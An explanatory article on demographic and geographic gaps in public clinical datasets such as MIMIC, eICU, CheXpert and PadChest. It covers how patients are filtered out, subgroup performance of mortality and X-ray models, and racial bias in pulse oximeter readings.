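# Diversity gaps in public clinical datasets, and All of Us, Nightingale and other collections built to close them

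## How clinical datasets become public, and who is left out on the way

Medical machine learning uses software, called a model, that learns patterns from past patients' data to detect disease, predict how a patient will fare or suggest a treatment. Developers train the model on one set of patients and test it on another. Hospitals produce most of this data in their ordinary work, including scans, laboratory results, doctors' notes and the electronic health record (EHR), a digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and visits made for care and billing. A few hospitals and research programmes have opened such data to outside researchers at little or no cost, and their collections have become standard material for the field.

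The patients in these collections do not represent the wider population well. Most live in a handful of wealthy countries, many went to large teaching hospitals, and in several of the best-known collections a large majority are white. Researchers use the term "diversity gap" for shortfalls in race, ethnicity, age, sex, income, disability or place. The gap matters because doctors may use a model on people its training data barely include, and the model may then make more mistakes. Since the late 2010s several programmes have tried to build more inclusive collections. The largest is the US All of Us Research Program, a national cohort (a defined group of people whose health data researchers collect, usually over years).

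Most clinical datasets described as public are not open for anyone to download. ASPE's *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research* (2026), a review for the planning office of the US health department, lists 27 publicly available training datasets of health-record text, nine of them synthetic. Eight are open for immediate download, and most of the others require a signed data use agreement, ethics board approval or a contract. Brain imaging is similar. Of the 146 datasets counted in *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), 46 were free to download and another 62 required the user to accept an agreement first.

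### From the patient to the file

A person has to see a doctor before their data can enter a clinical dataset. *Documentation of social determinants of health for patients with type 2 diabetes* (Kukhareva, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) used Epic Cosmos, which pools records from health systems that use software from Epic, the largest electronic health record vendor in the United States. The study included 12,031,927 adults with a recorded diagnosis and at least one visit, procedure or laboratory test between 2022 and 2024, about a third of all Americans with the disease. It missed anyone whose diabetes was undiagnosed or who had not received care in those three years, and people without insurance or a clinic nearby are more likely to be in that position.

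The woman's clinic must also be able to share its data. It needs a digital record system, technical staff who can extract the data, lawyers who will approve the release, and money. In written testimony to a US House committee, Obermeyer (2025) blamed "red tape and frictions in access" for how little researchers use American health records. Large academic hospitals are best able to meet these demands. Most real-patient datasets in the ASPE inventory come from acute care, meaning hospital treatment of sudden or severe illness, so a woman who manages her diabetes at a county clinic may never appear in them. *Gaps in Artificial Intelligence Research for Rural Health in the United States* found only 26 eligible studies between January 2010 and April 2025. Even in Epic Cosmos, Kukhareva and colleagues included only health systems that had submitted complete and continuous data since the end of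 2020 or earlier, which excluded all patients of clinics that joined later.

The next step is permission, and some datasets include only people who agree to join. This creates volunteer bias, because people who accept an invitation tend to differ from those who ignore it. A person with two jobs, no car or a bad history with doctors has more reasons to ignore it. Hospital datasets usually don't ask for consent. Ethics boards in Michigan and Florida, for example, waived informed consent for *PANCDetect*, a project on early detection of pancreatic cancer that drew on records from a network of 72 hospitals in the south-eastern United States. For the Epic Cosmos study, the University of Utah's board decided that the work did not count as research on human subjects, because Epic removes identities before the data reach the database. Patients cannot decline under such arrangements, so volunteer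 bias does not arise. The data are still biased, because they cover only people who came to the hospital, on the days they came, and only what the staff recorded.

Next, somebody has to join the pieces of each patient's record and remove what would identify the patient. If a patient uses two health systems whose computers do not connect, a test done in one looks in the other's file like a test the patient never had. ASPE describes the two de-identification methods that US privacy law offers. Safe Harbor requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most geographic detail below the level of a state. Expert Determination lets a qualified specialist certify that the risk of re-identification is very small, which can preserve more of the data but takes more work. Because Safe Harbor removes the patient's county, nobody can use the data to check how a model performs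 on rural patients. Kukhareva and colleagues also masked every count below ten, a sensible privacy precaution that affects the smallest groups most.

Last, a dataset's diversity can be checked only if someone recorded the relevant traits. Race and ethnicity are social categories that patients report or staff enter, sometimes by guessing, so they are easy to get wrong. In one set of heart scans from Boston, researchers who went back to the hospital records found that most patients listed as "Other" were Asian or had no recorded race. In another set, the hospital had recorded race at each admission, and a patient's entries did not always agree. Kukhareva and colleagues excluded everyone who had identified with more than one racial category, and could not identify patients of Middle Eastern or North African descent because Epic Cosmos had no field for it.

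Data on income, food and housing are even harder to find. The same study measured completeness, the proportion of patients with any answer on file, for 11 questions about money, food, housing, transport and partner violence. Completeness ranged from 11.2% to 31.5%, depending on the question and the group. The table shows three of the questions. The percentages are estimates from a random sample of 5,000 patients per group, adjusted for age, sex and health system.

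| Patients with an answer on file | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | American Indian or Alaska Native | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry that food would run out | 31.5% | 30.2% | 27.3% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| Difficulty paying for basics | 22.9% | 20.6% | 18.9% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| Emotional abuse by a partner | 14.5% | 13.8% | 12.2% | 11.4% | 11.2% | 11.8% |

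The shortfall for Black patients against white patients was small, and on the questions about food, housing and partner violence it could be chance. For the other four groups it was consistent. The bigger problem is how little data there is for any group. Even the best-completed question has no answer for more than two thirds of white patients. A researcher who drops incomplete records will therefore lose most of the data, and a somewhat larger share of Asian and Native American patients than of white patients. Researchers usually substitute an index of neighbourhood hardship calculated from the patient's address. Nearly every patient has one, but it describes the area, so it can't identify a poor household in a well-off district.

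### Why a few files serve everybody

Researchers soon use a dataset released for one purpose for many others, partly to save money. Each training example needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give, and in medicine the labeller is often a specialist whose time is expensive. A dataset that is already labelled, cleaned and cleared by lawyers saves a research group years. Comparing methods is an equally important reason to reuse data, because a new method can be shown to be better than an old one only if both run on the same data. Once a few groups have published results on a dataset, the next group has a strong reason to use it too.

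Competitions speed this up. In medical imaging, organisers publish a dataset, set a task and rank the entries. Later researchers widely reuse the data as a benchmark, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) note in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*. Studies that validate commercial products also reuse public data. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 192 datasets used to validate software for reading eye images, of which 45% came from existing public sources and only 21% reported ethnicity. The pattern is similar for text. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* covers 30 studies of how well language models summarise medical notes. Half of them used notes from intensive care, where most patients are never treated, and 19 used data from the United States.

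*Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that only 16% of the models used data from accessible open registries. The rest relied on data that outsiders cannot inspect, and 84% of the studies gave no breakdown by ethnicity. Researchers can therefore measure the gaps in public datasets, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether those in private datasets are larger or smaller.

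In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) searched the medical literature from 2015 to 2019 for studies that had trained deep-learning models (many-layered networks, the usual tool for reading images) on US patients for diagnostic tasks. They found 74 studies, and in 56 of these they could trace at least one group of patients to a particular state. California appeared in 22 studies, Massachusetts in 15, New York in 14, Pennsylvania in 5 and Maryland in 4. Thirty-four states did not appear. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of the traceable studies used patients from at least one of the three leading states, and about 60% used patients only from those states. The three states hold about a fifth of the US population.

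The widely repeated summary that nearly all the data came from three states is a little too strong, because another 18 of the 74 studies relied entirely on cohorts spanning several states, mostly from federal research consortia, industry trials and online image atlases. The count also gives a study of a few hundred patients the same weight as a study of a hundred thousand. The analysis did not test whether any model did worse in Alabama or Montana, but it did establish that most states had no traceable cohort in the research. Stanford HAI quotes Kaushal as saying that conditions more common in the missing places "won't even be on my radar," a problem that accuracy figures would not reveal.

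More recent reviews break the data down by country. Reinke and colleagues reviewed 249 imaging competitions from 2018 to 2023, comprising 458 tasks. Seventy per cent of the tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany. South America supplied data for 1.3% and Africa for 1.0%. North America appeared about 16 times as often as its share of world population would suggest, and Africa about a tenth as often. The typical task used data from a single hospital or centre, and only 26% of tasks included any information on age. The American share varies by field. In *State of abdominal CT datasets*, the United States accounts for 21% of public abdominal scan collections, but North America and Europe together still supply about three quarters.

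### How a gap becomes an error

A model can work well on people missing from its training data. Whether it does depends on how they differ from the people included, and it can fail in several ways.

The simplest problem is a shortage of examples. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, and a group that makes up 2% of patients contributes about 2% of the cases in that total. If the disease looks slightly different in that group, learning the difference reduces the total error only a little. Adding more data from the majority will not help much.

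On a child's X-ray, the growth plate, a band of cartilage near the end of a long bone, appears as a dark line that could be a fracture in an adult. A model trained only on adults has not learned to tell the two apart. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* found 20 publications that had tested such models on children. They used 16 distinct sets of child patients, half from a single centre.

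Measurement and labelling can also differ between groups, because scanners vary between hospitals and doctors decide whom to test. If doctors order fewer blood tests for Black patients than for white patients with the same complaint, some sick Black patients will have no abnormal result on file. The dataset then records them as healthy, and a model trained on it rates similar patients as low-risk. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* studied this mechanism in emergency patients at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Adding more patients does not fix the problem, because the new records have the same faulty labels. The test set has them too, so the model's mistakes count as correct answers.

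Finally, an ordinary test may not reveal any of this. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a model correctly flags. Suppose 95% of patients with a disease belong to a group in which the model's sensitivity is 90%, and 5% to a group in which it is 60%. The overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885, or 88.5%, which looks fine in a paper and is only 1.5 points below the figure for the large group. But in every thousand such patients, the model misses 95 of the 950 in the large group and 20 of the 50 in the small one, so a patient in the small group is four times as likely to have the diagnosis missed.

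Reporting results separately for each subgroup (a part of the dataset defined by a trait such as sex, race or age) would expose the problem, provided the subgroup is large enough. If a test set has 100 sick patients and five are from the small group, a model with a true sensitivity of 60% in that group will, by chance, catch at least four of the five about one time in three. In those cases it will appear to do about as well in that group as in others.

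*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined six open collections of echocardiograms, or ultrasound recordings of the heart. As published, only one of the six reported age, sex, and race or ethnicity, and one gave no demographic information. The researchers recovered the missing details for two more collections from hospital records. Three collections then had figures on race and ethnicity, one of them split into four cohorts. White patients made up between 42% and 85% of each cohort, while American Indian and Pacific Islander patients made up less than 2%. None of the collections recorded gender separately from sex.

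They then tested a published model that grades aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The data were 599 labelled scans from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, 505 of them from white patients and 27 from Black patients. The collection has three predefined test sets, each with four or five scans from Black patients. Averaged over the three, the model's accuracy (the mean of its scores on the three grades of disease) was 73.6% for white patients, with an uncertainty interval from 62.7% to 83.8%. For Black patients it was 62.7%, with an interval from 0% to 100%, which covers every possible score. The model could be much worse for Black patients, or better, and the largest open collections can't be used to find out because only the Boston set has labels for this disease. For Latino patients the average was 88.7%, higher than for white patients, but this figure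 is just as uninformative.

A group at Osaka Metropolitan University collected 545 validation studies of commercial radiology software, and only 77 included both demographic details and an analysis by subgroup, according to Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI systems already in clinical use. The software was more accurate than clinicians (82.9% against 77.3%) when patients came from the same country or city as the development data. For other patients, the software was 74.1% accurate and clinicians were 76.3% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with the worry about narrow data, but it is limited evidence because hospitals also differ in their equipment and cases. Poorer countries were also barely represented, with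 4.9% of the patient cohorts coming from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones.

### Representation and coverage

People who call a dataset "diverse" may mean that it has good representation or good coverage, and these goals can conflict. Representation is how closely a dataset's make-up matches that of the population it is meant to describe. Coverage is whether the dataset includes enough people from every group of interest, whatever each group's share of the population. Researchers need representation to estimate how common a disease is, and coverage to build a model that works for a small group or to test whether a model does.

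Borza, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage*, put both on one scale. They compare the cohort's distribution C with a target distribution P by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

D(C||P) = sum of c ln(c/p)

Here c is a group's share of the cohort, p is its share of the target, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all groups. A score of 0 means the cohort matches the target exactly, and larger scores mean a worse match. The target for representation is the population, usually based on census data. The target for coverage is an equal share for every group, which makes the smallest group as large as possible.

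Suppose a population is 40% young and 60% old. A cohort split 50/50 has a representation score of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6), or about 0.020. Its coverage score is 0 because the groups are equal. A cohort split 40/60 scores 0 on representation and 0.020 on coverage, and a 45/55 cohort scores about 0.005 on both. A cohort can score 0 on both only if the population itself divides equally, so recruiters otherwise have to choose a balance between the two.

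Borza and colleagues point out that a cohort of 1,000 people matching the US census would include only 18 aged 85 or over, too few for most statistical analyses and far too few to train a model on. To include enough of them, a programme must either be very large or recruit more older people than their share of the population, as All of Us has done for several under-studied groups.

The score ignores cohort size, so a cohort of 100 people and a cohort of 100,000 with the same mix get the same result, although only the larger may have enough people in each group. When used to measure representation, it also gives little weight to small groups. A cohort that leaves out a group forming 1% of the population but otherwise matches the census scores only 0.010, half the score of the harmless-looking 50/50 split above. The result also depends on which traits go into the calculation. Whitney (2023)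 used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, to track how closely the patients in a US collection of COVID-19 images matched the census over time. Such comparisons can include only traits that were recorded.

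## MIMIC: intensive care records from one Boston hospital

The best-known public collection of hospital records comes from a single teaching hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC, short for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a joint project of the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The earliest version held bedside-monitor recordings for about 90 patients, with details copied from paper charts. MIMIC-III, published in 2015, covers more than 40,000 intensive care patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Version 3.1 of its successor, MIMIC-IV, was released in October 2024 and covers 2008 to 2022. Both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV hold vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses. Researchers can also link MIMIC-IV to doctors' notes and to MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from the same hospital.

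In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the dataset. The hospital's ethics board waived the consent requirement, and the team included every patient who entered the emergency department or an intensive care unit, except those under 18 and those on a list of people who needed extra privacy protection. To meet the Safe Harbor rules, they replaced patient numbers with random ones and shifted each patient's dates into the future by a random amount. The intervals between a patient's events stay correct, but researchers can place an admission only within a three-year window, and everyone over 89 is recorded as 91.

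PhysioNet, a site for sharing medical data that went online in 1999, distributes MIMIC free of charge. Applicants must take a course in research ethics, supply a reference and sign an agreement not to try to identify anyone. In June 2026, staffing changes were causing significant delays in approval, according to PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026).

Few other hospitals offer anything like this, and researchers took it up quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reviewed 21 applications of software that learns treatment strategies by trial and error, and 15 of them used MIMIC-II or MIMIC-III. Users also share their code, so newcomers don't have to work out for themselves how to extract a blood pressure. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) credit MIMIC with making thousands of AI models possible. They examined a benchmark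 of four standard prediction tasks on MIMIC-III that several dozen other teams had already reused.

### Who is in the records

On its MIMIC-III page, PhysioNet describes the patients as a "diverse and very large population." The claim about size is easier to defend than the claim about diversity. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) report in *MIMIC-IV* that version 3.1 of the dataset includes 364,627 people, of whom 223,452 stayed in the hospital at least once and 141,175 only visited the emergency department. The table compares the race and ethnicity of the people who stayed, taken from Brown University's *Dataset Demographics*, with those of Boston residents in the 2020 census and with the national census figures that Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) quote in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*.

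| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Unknown or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, people admitted to hospital | 65.8% | 13.0% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| Boston residents | about 45% | about 19% | about 19% | about 11% | – |
| United States residents | 60.1% | 13.4% | 18.5% | 5.9% | – |

The share of Black patients is close to the national figure and well below the city's. Hispanic patients have the largest shortfall compared with either the country or the city. Even if every patient in the last column were Hispanic, the Hispanic share would reach only 16.4%. Some of the gap may come from how patients were recorded, because MIMIC has a single field for race and ethnicity, and staff may have entered some Hispanic patients only as white. The city is also an imperfect comparison, because the hospital draws on suburbs that are whiter than Boston and its patients are older than the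 general population, with a median age at admission of 61.

The column for unknown or other race combines the 5.8% of patients whom staff recorded as unknown, unable to answer or declining to answer with the 4.2% recorded as "other". In the MIMIC-III cohort that Röösli and colleagues studied, a catch-all category for everyone outside the four main groups made up 14% of intensive care stays, and 18.7% of those stays ended in death, compared with 12.9% for white patients. Researchers who drop patients of unknown race to get a clean comparison may therefore be dropping some of the sickest.

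Some groups in MIMIC-IV are too small to study. Its admitted patients include 481 American Indians or Alaska Natives and 257 Native Hawaiians or other Pacific Islanders.

### The intensive care filter

MIMIC-III includes only patients admitted to intensive care. MIMIC-IV is broader, but its detailed bedside data cover only the 65,366 intensive care patients, who make up 18% of the people in the database. Their median age is 66, compared with 48 for all patients, and 56% of them are men, although women are the majority in the database as a whole.

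Researchers usually then narrow the group further. Many prediction tasks use the first 48 hours of measurements, so they include only patients who stayed that long. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that only 31,142 of the 65,366 patients in MIMIC-IV qualified. Most of the others recovered enough to leave early and survived, but 1,994 died in the unit before the 48 hours were up, so a model built this way is trained without them.

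Studies that need a particular test narrow the patient pool further. *BOLD* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2024) covers intensive care patients whose oxygen was measured by both a finger sensor and an arterial blood test within five minutes. Of its 4,921 cases from MIMIC-IV, 69.8% were white, 6.8% Black and 3.3% Hispanic, and race was unknown for 17.2%. The study's criteria excluded patients from minority groups at a higher rate than white patients.

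### Other intensive care databases

Several other public databases offer intensive care records, and researchers often use them to test models built on MIMIC.

| Database | Source | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | One hospital in Boston | 2008–2022 | 94,458 stays |
| eICU | 208 hospitals across the United States | 2014–2015 | 200,859 stays |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | One university hospital in the Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 23,106 admissions |
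| HiRID | One university hospital in Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | Almost 34,000 admissions |
| Pediatric Intensive Care | One children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 13,941 stays |

eICU does most to close the geographic gap. Its hospitals all belonged to a programme in which the manufacturer Philips provides remote monitoring of intensive care patients. In BOLD, 35% of the eICU cases came from the South, 35% from the Midwest and only 8% from the Northeast. It did much less for racial make-up. Leaving out patients of unknown race, 82% of the eICU cases in BOLD were white, against 84% of those from MIMIC-IV. The share of Black patients was 11% against 8%. The records are also more than a decade old.

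The Chinese database adds children, whom MIMIC-IV excludes, and the European ones add other health systems and clinical practices. The Bern records have a reading every two minutes. But each of these databases, like MIMIC, comes from one large hospital. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* lists eight public intensive care databases, all from the United States, western Europe or China. CHoRUS, a newer American project, pools acute-care records from several hospitals.

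Hospitals also record different variables, which makes it hard to test a model built on MIMIC with foreign data. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers built it on MIMIC-IV and wanted to test it on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. The Dutch database lacked two clotting measures, carbon dioxide levels and a standard score for other illnesses, so the team had to train a reduced version on the variables the two databases shared. The Amsterdam results apply only to that version.

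### Testing MIMIC models in other hospitals

External validation, which tests a model on patients from a place or time not included in its training data, is still rare for MIMIC models, according to the review *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025).

Röösli and colleagues tested the most reused part of the MIMIC-III benchmark, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital from 17 kinds of measurement taken in the first 48 hours of intensive care. They first reproduced the published result on MIMIC patients that the model had not trained on. Then they ran the same model, unchanged, on 6,407 intensive care stays at Stanford in California, where 53% of patients were white, compared with 71% in the MIMIC group. They then retrained it on Stanford patients. The table gives sensitivity and AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher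 risk than a random patient who survived. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on MIMIC | 0.861 | 25.5% | 89.6% |
| Trained on MIMIC, tested at Stanford | 0.827 | 18.6% | 90.7% |
| Trained and tested at Stanford | 0.872 | 18.4% | 91.2% |

The AUROC fell only a little on the Stanford data. Sensitivity was poor everywhere, partly because the model flagged a patient only when it estimated the risk of death above 50%. A lower threshold would catch more deaths but raise more false alarms. Accuracy doesn't reveal the poor sensitivity, because about 10% of the Stanford stays ended in death, so a model that predicted survival for everybody would be right about 90% of the time.

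The model was also badly calibrated at Stanford. It predicted an average risk of death of 7.0%, but the actual rate was 10.2%.

At Stanford, Black and white patients died at similar rates (9.3% and 8.7%), but the model separated survivors from non-survivors much less well among Black patients. The same gap had appeared in Boston, and retraining on Stanford data widened it. A shortage of Black patients in the training data may be part of the reason, but Asian and Hispanic patients were even scarcer in the MIMIC group, and the model did slightly better for them at Stanford than for white patients. The evidence on Black patients is also limited, since Stanford had only 354 stays by Black patients, or about 33 deaths at a 9.3% death rate. The model's predictions were worse for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, than for privately insured patients when it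 was trained and tested in the same hospital, but not when it moved from Boston to Stanford.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites studies in which MIMIC models worked well in eICU or in local hospitals, for tasks such as predicting death or the need for a breathing tube. These findings are compatible with those from Stanford, because a model can keep performing well overall while performing worse for a subgroup.

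*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) helps to explain what gets lost when a model moves between hospitals. Pike trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients and tested them on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital and 43,878 patients from 204 eICU hospitals. A model that used the course of each patient's measurements over 48 hours had an AUROC of 0.870 in Boston and 0.819 in eICU. Pike then added when and how often staff had taken the measurements, which can be a useful clue because nurses check a patient more often when they are worried. This raised the AUROC to 0.876 in Boston but did not help in eICU, where it made the predictions slightly worse when Pike gave every hospital equal weight.

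Pike also tried a larger training set of 29,444 patients, which added the later Boston patients, but the timing information still gave no clear benefit in eICU. When the training data came from eICU, the timing information helped both in eICU hospitals held back for testing and in Boston, even with only 7,762 training patients. So for this purpose, a few thousand patients from many hospitals were more useful than a much larger number from one. Pike ran some of these comparisons after seeing the main results, and the gains were small, so the findings need to be replicated.

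The quantity of data varies, as does its timing. *TWICE* (2026) tested a model built at Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, on MIMIC-IV and eICU. A patient's 24-hour summary held an average of 154 values at Mass General Brigham, 84 in MIMIC-IV and 55 in eICU. Some of the difference may come from converting the records to a common format, but a hospital that adopts the model would have to convert its records too.

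Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI*, trained two kinds of model on 39,046 MIMIC-IV admissions and compared them on 50,650 test admissions, about three quarters of them from eICU. The aim was to find groups of patients for whom the choice of model makes a large difference. Bonsu listed 158 subgroups in advance and could calculate the required sample size for 156, of which only 57 (36.5%) were large enough to judge. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by one trait, such as age 80 or over, were large enough, but none defined by three traits were. The results also differed widely among the 145 hospitals that Bonsu could examine separately, so a check at one hospital is a weak guide to the next. The study measured disagreement between models, not whether either model serves a group badly.

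### Oxygen readings that run too high

The blood oxygen measurements in the records are sometimes wrong, and more often for some patients than for others. Every test described so far relied on the recorded measurements being correct.

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the devices tend to read too high on dark skin. An arterial blood sample is reliable but invasive, so staff take one less often. In hidden hypoxaemia, the oximeter shows an acceptable level of at least 88%, but the arterial sample shows a dangerously low level, below 88%.

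Wong and colleagues matched the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital encounters with the closest oximeter reading in the five minutes before it. The encounters came from eICU (44%), MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (7% together), and two health systems in Atlanta.

| Patients with hidden hypoxaemia | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
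| Oximeter reading 93–96% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| Oximeter reading 97–100% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

At a pulse oximeter reading of 93–96%, which many doctors would accept, about one Black patient in nine had dangerously low oxygen, compared with one white patient in fifteen. Patients with hidden hypoxaemia were also more likely to die in hospital, but the study's design cannot show that the missed readings caused the deaths. A 2024 review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, found that hidden hypoxaemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on harm is too limited for firm conclusions. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found the same racial gap outside intensive care, on the general wards of US veterans'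 hospitals.

Adding Black patients to the database would not fix this, just as it does not fix records in which doctors ordered too few blood tests. Suppose developers train a model to detect low oxygen and use the oximeter reading as the label. Among 1,000 Black patients with readings of 93–96%, all would be labeled "normal", and by the figures above about 109 of those labels would be wrong. Among 10,000, about 1,090 would be wrong. The error rate stays the same, so the larger sample would make the developers' estimates more precise without correcting the bias.

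*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* supports this in a more diverse group. It covered 24,504 COVID-19 patients with paired readings, only 41% of them white. Hidden hypoxaemia, which the study counted only at readings of 92–96%, occurred in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of white patients.

Data from more patients could help if the label did not depend on the oximeter. A model that predicts death, for example, might learn that a reading of 94% is more worrying in some people than in others, if the record contains something that distinguishes them. MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU don't record skin tone, and race is only a rough substitute. But the readings carry some information about ethnicity. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models predicted patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level with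 an AUROC of 0.72 when the oxygen level came from an oximeter and 0.60 when it came from an arterial line.

Correcting oximeter readings properly requires arterial samples from enough patients of every skin tone, and hospitals do not take them evenly. In the data Wong and colleagues used, staff took arterial samples in 5.6% of encounters with white patients, 2.8% with Black patients and 1.9% with Hispanic patients. The other remedy is a better device. Wong and colleagues report that US guidance from 2013 called for only two people with dark skin among the volunteers in a manufacturer's oximeter tests. Broader recruitment for these tests would do a lot to improve readings before they reach hospital records.

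### The case for open records

Most of this criticism was possible only because MIMIC and eICU are open. Röösli and colleagues could rerun the mortality benchmark because anyone who completes the training can obtain the data and the code. Bonsu did the subgroup audit alone and without a grant. Matos and colleagues turned three public databases into a set of 49,099 paired oxygen readings so that other teams can try to correct the error. Outsiders cannot run such checks on the private records behind most clinical models. Roger Mark, the MIT professor who helped found PhysioNet and died in 2026, had complained that "getting access to clinical and physiological data is extremely difficult."

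But the oximeter study needed more than open databases. Black patients made up 29.6% of its encounters, a far larger share than in MIMIC or eICU. Judging by the make-up of those databases in BOLD, roughly four in five of the Black patients must have come from the two Atlanta health systems, whose records are not on PhysioNet.

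## Public chest X-ray collections and missed diagnoses

Researchers train and test image-reading models on four large public collections of chest X-rays. One comes from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. The others are ChestX-ray14, from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH); CheXpert, from Stanford; and PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. One proposed use for these models is triage, sorting new X-rays so that doctors see the most urgent patients first. A sick patient whom the software labels healthy waits longer, and several studies have examined which patients it tends to miss.

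### The four collections

The table's counts for the American collections come from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The PadChest counts come from *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and include only images with the patient's age and sex on file. The last row comes from *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and covers only frontal images.

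| | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, Maryland | Stanford Hospital, California | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | San Juan Hospital, Alicante |
| Years | 1992–2015 | 2002–2017 | 2011–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| Images | 112,120 | 223,648 | 371,858 | 160,736 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 64,740 | 65,079 | 67,590 |
| Age and sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
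| Race or ethnicity | No | Added later | Through MIMIC-IV | No |
| Images labelled "no finding" | 53.7% | 9.0% | 34.8% | 36.1% |

The NIH Clinical Center treats patients free of charge and admits only people who have an illness that the institutes are studying. The other three collections come from general hospitals, but children are scarce in all four. People under 20 account for 6.1% of the images in ChestX-ray14, 2.2% in MIMIC-CXR and 0.9% in CheXpert.

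In 2021, MIMIC-CXR was the only one of the three American collections with race and insurance data, which researchers had to get from MIMIC-IV by matching patient numbers. About 100,000 of its X-rays have neither because the patients went only to the emergency department. Of the images with these data, 67.6% show white patients, 18.6% Black, 6.4% Hispanic, 3.2% Asian and 0.3% Native American, and 9.0% show patients on Medicaid. Stanford has since released race data for CheXpert. Yang and colleagues found that 56.4% of its images show white patients, 10.5% Asian patients and 5.4% Black patients, with the rest in a catch-all group.

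Disease rates also differ between the hospitals. Fluid in the lungs appears in 26.0% of the CheXpert images that Compton and colleagues used and in 1.2% of those from PadChest. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC-CXR images and 1.3% of ChestX-ray14 images. These differences matter as much as the differences in patient demographics.

### Labels extracted from reports

Having a radiologist label several hundred thousand images would cost too much, so the developers wrote software to extract labels from the report a radiologist had already written on each X-ray as part of the patient's care. Stanford's program applies hand-written rules to the text and marks each of 14 items as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. MIMIC-CXR uses labels from the same program, and ChestX-ray14 used a different text-mining method. For PadChest, from Alicante, physicians labelled 39,053 images by hand,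 and the team trained a neural network on those to label the rest. PadChest has by far the most detailed list of labels, with 174 findings and 19 diagnoses.

These are judgement labels, which record what a clinician thought. They can be wrong because the radiologist missed something or because the software misread the report. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier checks of the software's "no finding" label against radiologists. The software's F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases that get the label, was 0.77 on CheXpert and 0.54 on MIMIC-CXR, where a perfect labeller would score 1. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), labels are inconsistent even for common conditions such as an enlarged heart or fluid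 around the lungs.

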